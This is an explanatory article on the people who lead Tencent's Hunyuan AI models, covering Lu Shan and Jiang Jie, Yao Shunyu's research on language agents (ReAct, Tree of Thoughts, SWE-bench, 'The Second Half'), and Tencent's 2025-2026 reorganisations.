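# Who leads Tencent's Hunyuan models: Lu Shan, Jiang Jie and Yao Shunyu

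## Hunyuan under Lu Shan and Jiang Jie, 2023 to late 2025

Hunyuan, also written Hy, is the Chinese company Tencent's family of AI models for text, images, video, speech and 3D. As of December 2026 its leader is Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is Tencent's chief AI scientist. Since July 2026 Yao has also headed the Foundation Model Department, which Tencent formed by merging its language and multimodal departments (黄, 2026, *腾讯再调内部AI架构*, National Business Daily). Multimodal models handle images, video and sound as well as text. Yao was still speaking for the team in late November, when Yicai covered the team's public question session on Reddit in *Tencent's Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026).

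Hunyuan began under two engineers with long careers in Tencent's infrastructure: Lu Shan, president of the Technology and Engineering Group (TEG), and Jiang Jie, the vice president who presented the first model in 2023. Lu stayed in the chain of command when Tencent appointed Yao Shunyu in December 2025. Yao was to report to the company's president as chief scientist and to Lu as a department head, according to Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026).

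### How Tencent is organised

Pony Ma, a co-founder of Tencent, is its chairman and chief executive. The president is Martin Lau, a former Goldman Sachs banker who joined in 2005 to run strategy and investment and took over day-to-day operations in 2006, according to the World Economic Forum's *Martin Lau Chiping*. Tencent's *MA Huateng (Pony Ma)* lists the presidents of five of the business groups below them: Interactive Entertainment (the games business), Platform & Content, Weixin (the Chinese name of WeChat), Cloud and Smart Industries, and Technology and Engineering.

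Tencent created the cloud and content groups in a 2018 restructuring, its first in six years according to The Star's *Tencent restructures with eye on industrial internet as gaming business slows*. The restructuring also set up a committee, which TEG leads, to share basic technology across the company. Tencent's brochure for interns (腾讯, 2026) called TEG its core technical support platform. So Hunyuan was developed in a group that mainly supplies other groups. The cloud group, under Dowson Tong, sold access to the model, and the teams behind WeChat, games and advertising put it into their own products.

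### Lu Shan and Jiang Jie

Lu joined Tencent in 2000 from a smaller Shenzhen company, Liming Network Systems, with a computer science degree from the University of Science and Technology of China. According to the official biography, Tencent's *LU Shan*, Lu moved through the instant-messaging division, platform research and development, and the operations platform. Lu has led TEG since May 2012, which makes Lu the senior executive with line-management responsibility for Hunyuan from its launch. Jiang and Tong spoke at the public events where Tencent presented the models.

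Jiang came from data engineering. Synced's *Interview with Tencent Big Data Technology Team* (2017) records a 2016 account by Jiang, then general manager of Tencent's data platform and its chief data expert. Synced did not report when Jiang joined Tencent. Jiang said the platform began in January 2009 and described its three generations. The first used the open-source system Hadoop to process data in large batches, and grew from fewer than a hundred machines to about 30,000 by 2016. The second, from 2012, cut the delay from hours to minutes or seconds, so that recommendations could reflect what users had just done. The third was Angel, a machine learning system that Jiang's team started in 2014 with four people.

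Tencent later trained Hunyuan on Angel's successors. Training a machine-learning model means repeatedly adjusting a long list of numbers, its parameters. In the older system, Spark, every adjustment passed through a single point. Jiang told a technical summit that Tencent's platform could handle models of about 10 million dimensions but could barely run at 100 million. Angel spread the parameters over many servers. Each computing machine fetched the part it needed, worked on it and sent back the changes. Jiang said that training time for one task, predicting clicks on videos, fell from days to half an hour.

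Some reports give Jiang's rank as vice president and others as senior vice president. Tencent's statement on the 2023 launch gives the title as "Vice President of Tencent". Tencent's management page, *Our people*, lists five senior vice presidents, and Jiang is not among them. The page is undated, so the launch statement is better evidence, but both suggest that the rank is vice president.

### The launch of September 2023

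Tencent presented Hunyuan on 7 September 2023 at its annual cloud conference in Shenzhen. It said the model had over 100 billion parameters and was pre-trained on more than two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). These minimums give a ratio of roughly twenty tokens per parameter. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. In the Reuters report *China's Tencent debuts large language AI model, says open for enterprise use*, Ye compared Hunyuan with OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and Meta's Llama 2, which had 70 billion in 2023.

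Tencent offered the model to businesses first. Chinese companies could access it through Tencent Cloud, and Tencent had connected it to 50 of its own products, including its meeting, document and advertising services. Cao (2023) reported in *Tencent unveils Hunyuan foundation AI model for enterprises* that a chatbot for the public was still on hold.

Jiang acknowledged that rivals had moved earlier, saying that China already had more than 130 large language models by July and that "a war of a hundred models has begun". According to Yicai's *China's Tencent Unveils Its First General Large Language AI Model Hunyuan*, Jiang put Hunyuan ahead of ChatGPT-3.5 in many respects and behind ChatGPT-4. For example, Jiang said Hunyuan could write a 4,000-word article, while ChatGPT-3.5 stopped at 1,000 words.

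Reports differ on how much Hunyuan reduced false answers, and compared with what. Cui, in *Tencent debuts large language model Hunyuan*, reported Jiang's argument that most language models were fit only for casual uses in which mistakes do little harm, and his claim that Hunyuan had cut "delusional answers" by at least 30 percent. Cui named no point of comparison. Ye reported 30 percent less hallucination than Llama 2. Gao, in *China's tech giant Tencent releases a large language model Hunyuan*, reported a reduction of 30 to 50 percent compared with ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0. Gao's version would be by far the strongest claim, and it is hard to reconcile with Jiang's admission that Hunyuan trailed ChatGPT-4. Llama 2 seems the likelier baseline. The figure is relative in any case, so if the other model invented something in 20 answers out of 100, a cut of 30 percent would leave 14. Ye added that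 nobody had independently verified Tencent's claims.

### From the first model to Hy2

By the following summer Tencent had a much larger model of a different design. *大模型发展趋势及腾讯公司自主创新实践* (司, 2024) described a mixture-of-experts Hunyuan language model with a trillion parameters. The paper also claimed that Hunyuan beat GPT-4 Turbo on tests in Chinese, but this is Tencent's own claim, since the author heads the company's research institute.

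An ordinary, or "dense", model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture of experts divides parts of the network into parallel blocks, called experts, and adds a small router. For each token, the router scores the experts, sends the token to the few that score highest, and combines their outputs. The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, while the active count, the number of parameters used for each token, determines how much calculation each token requires.

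Hy3, a later model in the family, has 295 billion parameters in total and 21 billion active, according to 郑 (2026) in *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯*, so each token uses about 7 percent of the network. The usual rule of thumb of two arithmetic operations per active parameter gives about 42 billion operations per token, compared with 590 billion for a dense model of the same total size. This reduces computation but not memory use, since the machines still have to hold all 295 billion parameters.

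Training a model of this kind requires coordinating thousands of processors, which drew on Jiang's earlier field. Si (司) reported that the current version of Angel trained large models 2.6 times as efficiently as the leading open-source frameworks and halved the computing cost for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Tencent released a Hunyuan app for consumers, the assistant Yuanbao, in May 2024, eight months after the business launch.

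In early 2025 Tencent split its main language models into Turbo S, which answered quickly, and T1, which reasoned at length before answering. Turbo S combined a mixture of experts with Mamba, a type of layer whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than to the square of the length as in standard attention. For the May 2025 version of Turbo S, Tencent reported improvements of over 10 percent in science and technical reasoning, 24 percent in coding and 39 percent in competition mathematics. KrASIA's *Tencent doubles down on agentic AI with latest Hunyuan updates* attributed the gains partly to more pre-training on text and partly to post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The post-training of Turbo S included a method that combined long and short chains of reasoning.

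Tong said that Turbo S ranked among the top eight models in the world on Chatbot Arena, an outside leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and that in China only DeepSeek ranked higher. That is a respectable place for a company that had started late, though these votes reflect what people like to read as well as what is correct.

Tencent was also releasing more of its models with open weights, which anyone could download and run on their own machines. In 2023, business customers could fine-tune Hunyuan, but they accessed it through Tencent's cloud. The 3D model was especially popular, with more than 1.6 million downloads by May 2025. Tencent planned a set of small language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

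The last language model of this period was Hunyuan 2.0, or Hy2, in late 2025. Tencent rated it as leading within China in complex reasoning and text generation, according to 李 (2025), in *架构重组、引入OpenAI顶尖人才 腾讯的AI战略要变了?*, a report for the news site Huanqiu. Two years earlier, Jiang had measured Hunyuan against OpenAI.

### The restructuring of spring 2025

In April 2025, according to 李's *姚顺雨，完成腾讯混元组织大一统* (2026), Tencent divided the Hunyuan team in two. A Large Language Model Department took text, and a Multimodal Model Department took images, video, sound and 3D. Shenzhen Daily's *Tencent restructures AI unit* (2025) described two supporting departments. The Data Platform Department managed data for large models end to end, and the Machine Learning Platform Department ran a common system for training models, operating them and processing big data.

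Shenzhen Daily did not name any of the four heads. Bo Liefeng joined Hunyuan that July, after the split, and later led the multimodal department, according to Yicai's *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan's Multimodal AI Team, Source Says* (2026).

The stated purpose was speed. Two specialised departments could each develop their own kind of model, while data and training systems became shared services. The change followed a regrouping of four AI products, including Yuanbao and the QQ browser. Tencent let products like these use good open-source models from outside alongside Hunyuan. This protected users from Hunyuan's weaknesses, but also meant that a Tencent product could succeed without Hunyuan improving.

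The drawback was that work on the models was split among four departments. Two designed the models, and two others held the data and the training systems. Outside Hunyuan, Tencent's cloud group had its own AI unit and the Youtu Lab, and a separate research laboratory, the AI Lab, lasted until March 2026. Dividing people this way tends to divide computing power too, because each team needs machines for its own experiments. Tencent's later reorganizations suggest that the split was a problem. In December 2025 it put both the language department and a new department for training systems under Yao, and in July 2026 it reunited language and multimodal work, citing better coordination as one reason.

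Reporting from 2026 identified other weaknesses. Zheng (郑) wrote that the Hunyuan team had focused heavily on its position in public rankings, and that its training data had been plentiful but not good enough. Yicai judged that progress on multimodal models had been limited. The video model released in November 2025 could not generate matching sound and pictures in one step, which models from Alibaba, ByteDance and Kling AI could all do the following year. Hunyuan did better on images. Its image model, released in September 2025, still ranked first among Chinese open-source models on the LMArena leaderboard in July 2026.

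Tencent's leaders defended their approach as patient. At the 2023 launch, Jiang said that large Chinese companies should develop their models step by step and be frank about the gap with foreign firms. Tong argued that starting with business customers balanced the excitement over chatbots against the practical need to cut costs and protect data. According to a summary by the business school IMD, Ma presented the 2025 reorganisation as a way to get both fast product work and deep research on models. When Tencent announced Yao's appointment in December 2025, it still said that research on large models is closely tied to engineering, and cited as evidence that more than 900 of its internal applications and services used Hunyuan, up from 50 at the launch. Those figures measure how widely Tencent had deployed the model, which was the part of the job that TEG had always done well.

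## Yao Shunyu's research on language agents, 2022 to 2025

Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨, also known as Vinces Yao) is best known for his work on language agents, which are language models that take actions, such as searching the web or running code, and use the results to choose the next step. A different researcher whose name is romanised the same way moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind.

Tencent's Yao comes from Hefei, in Anhui province, and won a gold medal at the Asia-Pacific Informatics Olympiad in 2014, according to Caixin. Yao then studied in Tsinghua University's Yao Class, a selective computer science programme named after the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, and started a doctorate at Princeton in 2019. Yao had worked on computer vision during an exchange at MIT in 2018, but switched to language. Most researchers were then using BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, but Yao chose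 OpenAI's GPT-2, which writes text one token at a time.

Yao had stints at Microsoft, IBM, Google and Sierra, a startup that makes customer service agents, during the doctorate. Princeton scheduled the defence of Yao's thesis, advised by Karthik Narasimhan, for 2 May 2024 (Princeton University, 2024), and Yao joined OpenAI that June. The thesis, *Language Agents* (Yao, 2024), presented language agents as a new category because they reason in language in order to act, whereas earlier agents relied on extensive hand-written rules or learning.

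### ReAct

The idea for ReAct grew out of text adventure games. In 2019 Yao began training GPT-2 to play them, which led to an agent called CALM. Yao wrote in the April 2025 essay *The Second Half* that CALM needed millions of steps of reinforcement learning to improve at one game and could not transfer what it learned to another. People do much better on their first try at a new game than CALM did. Yao attributed this to their ability to think between moves, for example by reasoning that the dungeon is dangerous, so they need a weapon, so they should look in the locked chest.

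*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a procedure. An ordinary agent receives an observation, picks an action from a set A and receives another observation. ReAct enlarges the set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. An action from L, called a "thought", is text that changes nothing in the outside world and is only added to the context, the running record the model uses to choose its next action.

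For the main tests the researchers did no training. They gave PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, a few worked examples and let it continue in the same pattern. One example question was which magazine started first, *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women*. The model had three possible actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on the page, or finish with an answer. The loop goes like this:

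1. A thought sets the plan, which is to find both starting dates. The action is a search for *Arthur's Magazine*, and the observation gives its years as 1844 to 1846.
2. A thought notes 1844 and moves on to the other magazine. The action is a search for *First for Women*, and the observation gives 1989.
3. A thought compares the two years. The action is to finish with *Arthur's Magazine*.

The team tested the method on four benchmarks. HotpotQA has questions that draw on two or more Wikipedia articles, and FEVER has claims to check against Wikipedia. ALFWorld is a text game of household chores. WebShop, which Yao and other Princeton researchers had built earlier in 2022, is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products. All figures below are percentages, and the ALFWorld figures are for the best of several runs.

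| Test | Direct answer | Reasoning only | Actions only | ReAct | Best trained system compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, exact answers | 28.7 | 29.4 | 25.7 | 27.4 | 67.5 |
| FEVER, accuracy | 57.1 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 89.5 |
| ALFWorld, games completed | – | – | 45 | 71 | 37 |
| WebShop, purchases meeting every requirement | – | – | 30.1 | 40.0 | 29.1 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct scored lower than both chain of thought, which is plain step-by-step reasoning, and answering directly. To find out why, Yao and colleagues labelled 200 attempts by hand. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56 percent of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors caused 47 percent of ReAct's failures, against 16 percent for chain of thought. In ReAct, the model often got stuck repeating the same thought and action. Another 23 percent of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned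 nothing useful.

Combining ReAct with chain-of-thought prompting worked better than using either alone. When ReAct had no answer after seven steps, the researchers took the majority answer from 21 separate chains of thought, which scored 35.1 percent on HotpotQA. Starting with chains of thought and falling back on ReAct worked best on FEVER, at 64.6 percent. Both scores were far below those of systems trained for these tests.

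The evidence for ReAct was stronger on ALFWorld and WebShop. On ALFWorld, ReAct used two examples per prompt and beat a system trained on about 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task. Its success rate was 71 percent with the best of six prompts and 57 percent on average, both well ahead of the trained system. On WebShop, human experts still did much better than ReAct, with a success rate of 59.6 percent.

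*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed ReAct's gains on tasks like ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task at hand, rather than to interleaving thoughts with actions. It also found that changes as trivial as using synonyms could upset the results. This is a serious problem for ReAct as a prompting technique. It does not fully explain why ReAct originally outperformed actions-only prompts, since those contained the same examples with the thoughts removed, but that gap may have depended a good deal on the model and the wording.

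A small training experiment in *ReAct* proved a better indication of later developments. With prompting alone, ReAct was the worst of four methods on the smaller PaLM models, with 8 and 62 billion parameters. After training on 3,000 successful attempts, it was the best, and the trained 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion-parameter model.

AI companies later trained models to follow this kind of loop without worked examples. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model in *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which looks at a screenshot, reasons about what to do, clicks or types, and repeats. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), on models for industrial 3D printing, still describes the prompting version with the same three Wikipedia actions.

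### Tree of Thoughts

A model that writes one chain of reasoning cannot easily recover from a bad first step. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with an idea from the 1950s, when Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and others described problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions. The language model both generates and evaluates the branches, while an ordinary program keeps track of the tree.

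The main test was the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Take 4, 9, 10 and 13:

- **Propose.** The model lists possible first steps. One is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Another is 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.
- **Score.** The model rates whether each set of remaining numbers can still reach 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It does this three times for each candidate. The numbers 10, 13 and 13 cannot make 24, so a good rating removes that branch.
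- **Search.** The program keeps the five best candidates and asks for the next step from each. From 4, 4 and 10, the step 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

This is breadth-first search, which advances several branches together. For small crosswords, the researchers used depth-first search, which follows the most promising branch until it fails and then backs up. The scores only need to be good enough to guide the search.

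On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 7.3 percent when it answered directly and 4.0 percent with a chain of thought. About 60 percent of the chain-of-thought attempts had failed after the first equation. Taking the majority answer from 100 chains raised the chain-of-thought score only to 9.0 percent. With Tree of Thoughts, GPT-4 solved 45 percent when it kept one candidate at each step and 74 percent when it kept five.

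Searching took about 5,500 generated tokens per puzzle, roughly 80 times as many as one chain of thought, and cost $0.74 at the prices of the time. A fairer comparison gives the older method a similar budget. With 100 chains per puzzle, at $0.47, at least one was right in 49 percent of games, although a user would still have to pick it out. Searching still did better, but its lead was 25 percentage points rather than the 70 it had over a single chain.

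The gain also depended on the task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a simple version of Tree of Thoughts scored 90 percent, compared with 86 percent for chain of thought. On StrategyQA, a general-knowledge test, it scored 83 percent, compared with 82 percent. Yao and colleagues recommended the method only for problems where chain of thought does poorly.

They also tested whether proposing steps or judging them mattered more. The success rate in the Game of 24 was 64 percent when GPT-4 proposed steps and the weaker GPT-3.5 judged them, and 31 percent when the roles were reversed. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) also found that the strength of larger models lies in generating steps rather than in judging them.

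Reasoning models now do much of what the outside program did. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), that system learned through reinforcement learning to plan a search over many steps and to backtrack when necessary. The model itself decides when to backtrack, and nobody has to design a tree for each kind of problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still covers Tree of Thoughts, with the Game of 24 as its example.

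### SWE-bench

Yao was also a co-author, though not a lead author, of *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a test that had a large influence on coding agents. The researchers collected real problems from GitHub, a site for sharing and discussing code. They started with about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 popular Python projects and kept those that resolved a reported issue and came with tests. They also required at least one test to fail before the change and pass after it, which left 2,294 problems.

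The model receives the issue and the code and must write a change that passes the tests. The projects average 438,000 lines, while the human solutions edit about 33, so much of the work is finding where to make the change. Claude 2, the best model at first, resolved 1.96 percent of the issues. When the researchers gave it the files the human programmer had edited, it still resolved only 4.8 percent.

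Later models have scored much higher. By November 2025 Anthropic was reporting 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that human reviewers had checked. The scores are only loosely comparable, because the problem sets differ and the later models worked as agents that could run code and try again, whereas Claude 2 had to write its change in one attempt.

The benchmark's design has stayed useful longer than its scores because a program can check the answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains why this matters for training. A program can check that the sum of the primes below 20 is 77 and reward only that answer. An explanation of opportunity cost has no single right answer, so its score has to rest on learned human preferences. Software tests also allow automatic checking, and Jimenez and colleagues released 19,000 further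 problems for training alongside the benchmark.

### Operator and Deep Research

At OpenAI, Yao worked on the agents Operator and Deep Research. Operator, released on 23 January 2025, used its own web browser for tasks such as filling in forms and ordering groceries. Deep Research, released on 2 February, searched the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then wrote a report with citations.

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) lists Yao among 18 people under "Core". It names six others as foundational research contributors, and Yao is not among the leads. For Deep Research, OpenAI lists Yao as one of 13 core research contributors, below two research leads and a group of foundational contributors. Yao's personal homepage listed both projects as selected work in February 2025, so the credits don't refer to the other researcher of the same name.

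So Yao was a central member of both teams but did not lead either. The credits do not describe individual tasks, and it would be a stretch to call either product an application of *ReAct* by its inventor, even if the loop is similar. The Innovators Under 35 award profile *Shunyu Yao* also uses the phrase "core contributor".

Both agents did much better than earlier systems but still fell well short of people on harder work. The model behind Operator completed 38.1 percent of tasks on OSWorld, a test of general computer use, compared with 22.0 percent for the previous best system and 72.4 percent for people. Its success could also depend on how a request was worded. OpenAI reported that in one set of trials it found a suitable London concert hall in 8 of 10 attempts when the request gave exact hours and a hint about the site's filters, but in only 3 of 10 without them. In July 2025 OpenAI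 merged Operator into a new agent mode in ChatGPT.

### "The Second Half"

Yao published the short essay *The Second Half* on a personal website in April 2025, while still at OpenAI. The essay, based on talks at Stanford and Columbia, argues that AI research should now put more effort into choosing and measuring tasks than into inventing new training methods.

Yao says that in the first half, prestige went to methods. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, had more than 160,000 citations, while the report on the main translation test used to judge it had about 1,300. Yao thinks this was reasonable, since methods were harder to invent than tests and one good method could help with many tasks.

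The essay then divides reinforcement learning into three parts. The algorithm is the rule by which an agent learns from rewards. The environment is the world it acts in, including the actions available. The priors are what it knows before it starts. Researchers spent decades mostly on algorithms. OpenAI then worked hard to turn games, websites and whole computers into training environments, but an agent that learned in one domain could not transfer its skill to another. The missing part was prior knowledge, which came from outside reinforcement learning, through training language models on huge amounts of text.

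Prior knowledge was enough for chatting but not for using a computer or playing games, so Yao adds the idea from *ReAct* of treating reasoning as a kind of action. In classical theory, this should make an agent perform worse, because it adds an endless number of useless thoughts to the agent's options. If one of two boxes holds $1 million, for example, a random choice is worth $500,000 on average. With a thousand boxes it is worth $1,000, and with endless empty boxes it is worth nothing. Yao argues that a language model does not choose at random, because its earlier training has taught it which thoughts tend to help. Yao admits that this is an intuition and not a full explanation.

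Yao's "recipe" consists of language training, large amounts of data and computing power, and reasoning combined with action. Once it works, most new methods lose their value. A researcher's special technique might improve results on one task by 5 percent, while the next general reasoning model improves them by 30 percent without being designed for that task. Harder benchmarks do not help for long, because models built with the same recipe soon solve them too.

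Yet these high scores had done little for the economy, which Yao calls the utility problem. He blames differences between tests and real work, and gives two examples. In tests, an agent usually receives a task, works alone and gets a score, whereas a real customer service agent has to keep talking to the customer. Tests also treat tasks as independent and average the results, whereas a software engineer gets better at a project by working on it for months. Yao wants researchers to question such assumptions, build tests closer to real use, and then improve the recipe where it fails.

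### How the argument has held up

The claim that reinforcement learning "finally generalizes" is the part of the essay most open to challenge. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in August 2024 that nobody had convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain, at scale. Winning a game gives a clear reward, but it is hard to say what the objective reward for summarising an article would be. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, Aidan McLaughlin objected that such models did badly on the problems people should care about.

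Deep Research is a fairly good reply to both. OpenAI trained it on browsing tasks with the methods it had used for o1, and it scored 26.6 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, compared with 9.1 percent for o1. Some of that gain must come from its browser and programming tool. The exam also has fixed answers, so the result does not settle Karpathy's point about summaries. Yao lists creative writing among the tasks that the recipe can handle, but this part of the claim has the weakest support because no program can check whether a story is good.

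Readers raised other objections in a Hacker News thread on *The Second Half* (2025). One wrote that Claude could handle a small software project but became confused as it grew. That was a fair complaint in April 2025, but by late 2026 leading models often finished programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Another reader disputed that OpenAI had "solved" the video game Dota, because its agent played a restricted version against professionals who had no time to study it. That objection seems right, but it barely affects the essay's argument.

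The essay was also slightly premature in counting a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad among AI's achievements, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not announce gold-level scores on the full contest until July 2025. Those results lend some support to Yao's argument that the recipe would soon beat harder tests.

The utility problem is harder to judge. National output is too coarse a measure for products like Operator, which was less than three months old when the essay appeared. One programmer in the Hacker News thread had found that models did better in everyday work than in tests, because much of that work is routine. If so, tests can understate as well as overstate how useful models are, which is still a reason to build better ones.

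Researchers had already begun to change the first of the two habits that Yao criticises. Yao's own τ-bench, from 2024, has a simulated customer talk to the agent during the task. Products have changed in the same way, and since February 2026 Deep Research users have been able to interrupt and redirect a search.

The second habit is built into SWE-bench. Its 2,294 problems come from only 12 projects, an average of about 190 each, and the standard score treats each problem as a separate task. An engineer who had fixed 189 bugs in the same code would find the next one easier, but the benchmark doesn't reward an agent for learning this way.

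## The December 2025 appointment and the reorganisations of 2026

Tencent reorganised Hunyuan four times between December 2025 and September 2026, each time putting more of the work under Yao Shunyu. Tencent itself announced the December and July rounds, and Caixin reported the March round from an internal notice. The September round, which gave Yao control of training data, is known only from press reports.

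### The hiring

Tencent's recruiters noticed Yao at an academic conference in 2024 and stayed in touch for more than a year, according to Zhang Qian's column *执掌腾讯AI的姚顺雨，坐到了马化腾旁边* (2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Yao had left OpenAI for Tencent. Tencent called the story a rumour and did not confirm the hire until 17 December.

Accounts differ on when Yao arrived. Zhang gives December 2025, as does *54岁的马化腾旁边坐着28岁的姚顺雨* (2026), a report by the newspaper China Fund News (中国基金报). Pandaily's *Tencent AI Lab Deputy Director Yu Dong Reportedly Departs* (2025) gives only the second half of 2025.

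Yao probably started work in the autumn and received the title in December, though neither of the two details suggesting this is strong. On 12 December, five days before the announcement, DoNews reported that Tencent had brought in talent from OpenAI while restructuring the Hunyuan team. Huang (黄) also wrote that in June 2026 Dowson Tong praised Yao's work over the *da ban nian* since joining, a phrase that usually means well over half a year. June is at most six months after mid-December, but nine months after September.

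Tencent released Hy2 on 5 December. Pandaily's *Tencent Steps Up Core AI Push* (2025) counts the model among the early results of the reorganisation, although Tencent did not announce the reorganisation until twelve days after the release. Even if Yao started in September, he would have had only about three months to influence Hy2.

### Three departments and two reporting lines

Tencent announced three posts for Yao in December. Yao is chief AI scientist in the CEO/President's Office and reports to Martin Lau in that role. According to Caixin, Yao also heads the Large Language Model Department and the new AI Infra Department, reporting to Lu Shan in both roles. Reporting to Lau gives Yao direct access to top management, while the engineers stay in TEG.

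Tencent presented AI Infra as one of three new departments. According to Li (李), who drew on Tencent's own account, AI Infra builds the systems for training and running models, AI Data is responsible for training data and evaluation, and the Data Computing Platform Department connects Tencent's big-data systems with its machine learning systems.

Not all of the departments were new. The Key Executives, a business site that quoted the internal announcement, listed only AI Infra and Data Computing Platform as new. It reported that Tencent had renamed its existing data platform AI Data and dissolved the Machine Learning Platform Department. Z Finance's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026), a survey of the people who run data at Chinese AI companies, instead reports that Tencent split the old data platform into AI Data and Data Computing Platform. Both accounts can be right if most of the old department became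 AI Data and some of its staff moved to Data Computing Platform.

In its recruitment brochure for interns, Tencent says the renamed department, AI Data, builds the systems that crawl, clean, label, buy and synthesise data for every stage of training. The department also evaluates the Hunyuan models and uses the results to guide improvements.

According to Z Finance, Liu Yuhong and Chen Peng headed the other two departments, AI Data and Data Computing Platform respectively, and both reported to Jiang Jie. Liu had joined Tencent in 2005, built its real-time data systems and later led work on Hunyuan's trillion-parameter model. Z Finance published this ten months after the event and warns that some positions in its survey may be wrong or out of date. Still, the arrangement is plausible, since both departments grew out of the data operation that Jiang had run for years.

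Tencent had therefore divided the development of Hunyuan's language models between two executives in the same group. Yao was in charge of the model builders and the training systems, while Jiang was in charge of the data and evaluations that Yao's teams needed.

### Recruits and a departure

Tencent was also trying to hire from its competitors. DoNews reported on 12 December, citing unnamed sources, that Tencent was offering ByteDance's AI researchers double their pay and recruiting new PhD graduates. Cheng's article *Tencent's Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change*, which KrASIA translated from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, reported that Tencent had hired several people from the infrastructure and post-training teams of Seed, ByteDance's model research division. By October 2026, according to Z Finance, Tencent and other rivals had spent about six months offering ByteDance's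 data specialists three times their pay. Tencent has not confirmed any of these offers.

National Business Daily reported on 30 January 2026 that the researcher Pang Tianyu would join the multimodal team, which was then a separate department that Yao did not lead.

The best-known researcher to leave was Yu Dong, deputy director of Tencent's AI Lab. Yu was one of the first researchers to apply deep learning successfully to speech recognition. He had joined Tencent in 2017 and contributed to Hunyuan's work on text and multimodal generation. Pandaily reported his departure on 30 December 2025, based on an account in the Chinese outlet AI Emergence, which cited several independent sources. The sources attributed his departure to personal career plans, and Tencent did not comment. The report came less than two weeks after Yao's appointment, but it contains no evidence of a connection between the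 appointment and Yu's departure.

### The end of the AI Lab

Tencent dissolved the AI Lab less than three months later. Caixin's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026) described an internal notice of 20 March. Tencent kept only the lab's centre for collaboration with universities and moved some of the staff to the Hunyuan team under Yao. Cheng later reported that the core researchers had gone to the Large Language Model Department.

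The same notice changed two other reporting lines. Jiang Jie would no longer oversee the lab, and the head of the multimodal department would report to Lu Shan. Caixin's English report does not name the multimodal head's previous superior, who was probably Jiang. The changes put Lu directly above both of Hunyuan's model departments.

Jiang seems to have given up the lab and any remaining role in developing the models, but stayed on as a vice president with responsibility for data. Caixin's Chinese headline that day went further than the English article, calling Jiang the head of large models and saying that Jiang's work had passed to Yao. Not all of it can have, because the multimodal department went to Lu and, according to Z Finance, AI Data did not pass to Yao until September.

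### Yao's position in spring 2026

In May rumours spread that Yao was about to leave. Tencent denied them on 14 May, calling the story pure invention, DoNews reported. Tencent had also denied the September 2025 report of Yao's hiring, so this denial alone was not conclusive. But Yao did stay, and he took on more departments in the following months.

Zhang writes that Yao's first task was to find out what was wrong with Hunyuan, and that Yao concluded the previous team had mixed benchmark questions into the training data. A model trained this way can score well on a test by remembering the answers but still do poorly on real work. Yao asked Lau to have top management ignore public rankings for at least a year after the new model's release, and Tencent accepted. The team also dropped its mid-year performance reviews and aimed for results every two or three months and a major version every six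 months. Zhang's column is admiring and gives no source for most of this, but its account of the rankings agrees with Zheng's criticism of the earlier team.

Computing power was a harder problem, because Yao could request it but not allocate it. A Hunyuan researcher told 36Kr that Yao was keener to move fast than Tencent's senior management and had repeatedly pressed executives for more computing power. Tencent's capital spending was 79.2 billion yuan (about $11.7 billion) in 2025, compared with Alibaba's 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026. Both totals include spending outside AI, so they are only a rough guide to the computing power available to each company's researchers.

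Tencent then sharply raised its capital spending, which Zhang puts at 52.8 billion yuan for the second quarter of 2026, two thirds of the total for all of 2025. Lau told investors that Tencent could have made a profit of more than 30 percent by reselling computing capacity it had already paid for, but preferred to keep it for its own models and applications. That decision favoured Yao's teams.

### The Foundation Model Department

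On 23 July Tencent announced that it was merging the Large Language Model Department and the Multimodal Model Department into a Foundation Model Department under Yao. Caixin and Huang both give that date, with Caixin specifying the afternoon, but Yicai dates the announcement to 24 July. Tencent said it wanted to make research and collaboration more efficient and to see how capable a model that handles every kind of input can become.

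The merger ended the split of spring 2025 after little more than a year. Before it, Yao and the head of the multimodal department both reported to Lu. Afterwards, Yao was in charge of all of Hunyuan's models. Caixin saw the move partly as an attempt to change the outside view that Tencent had fallen behind in multimodal models.

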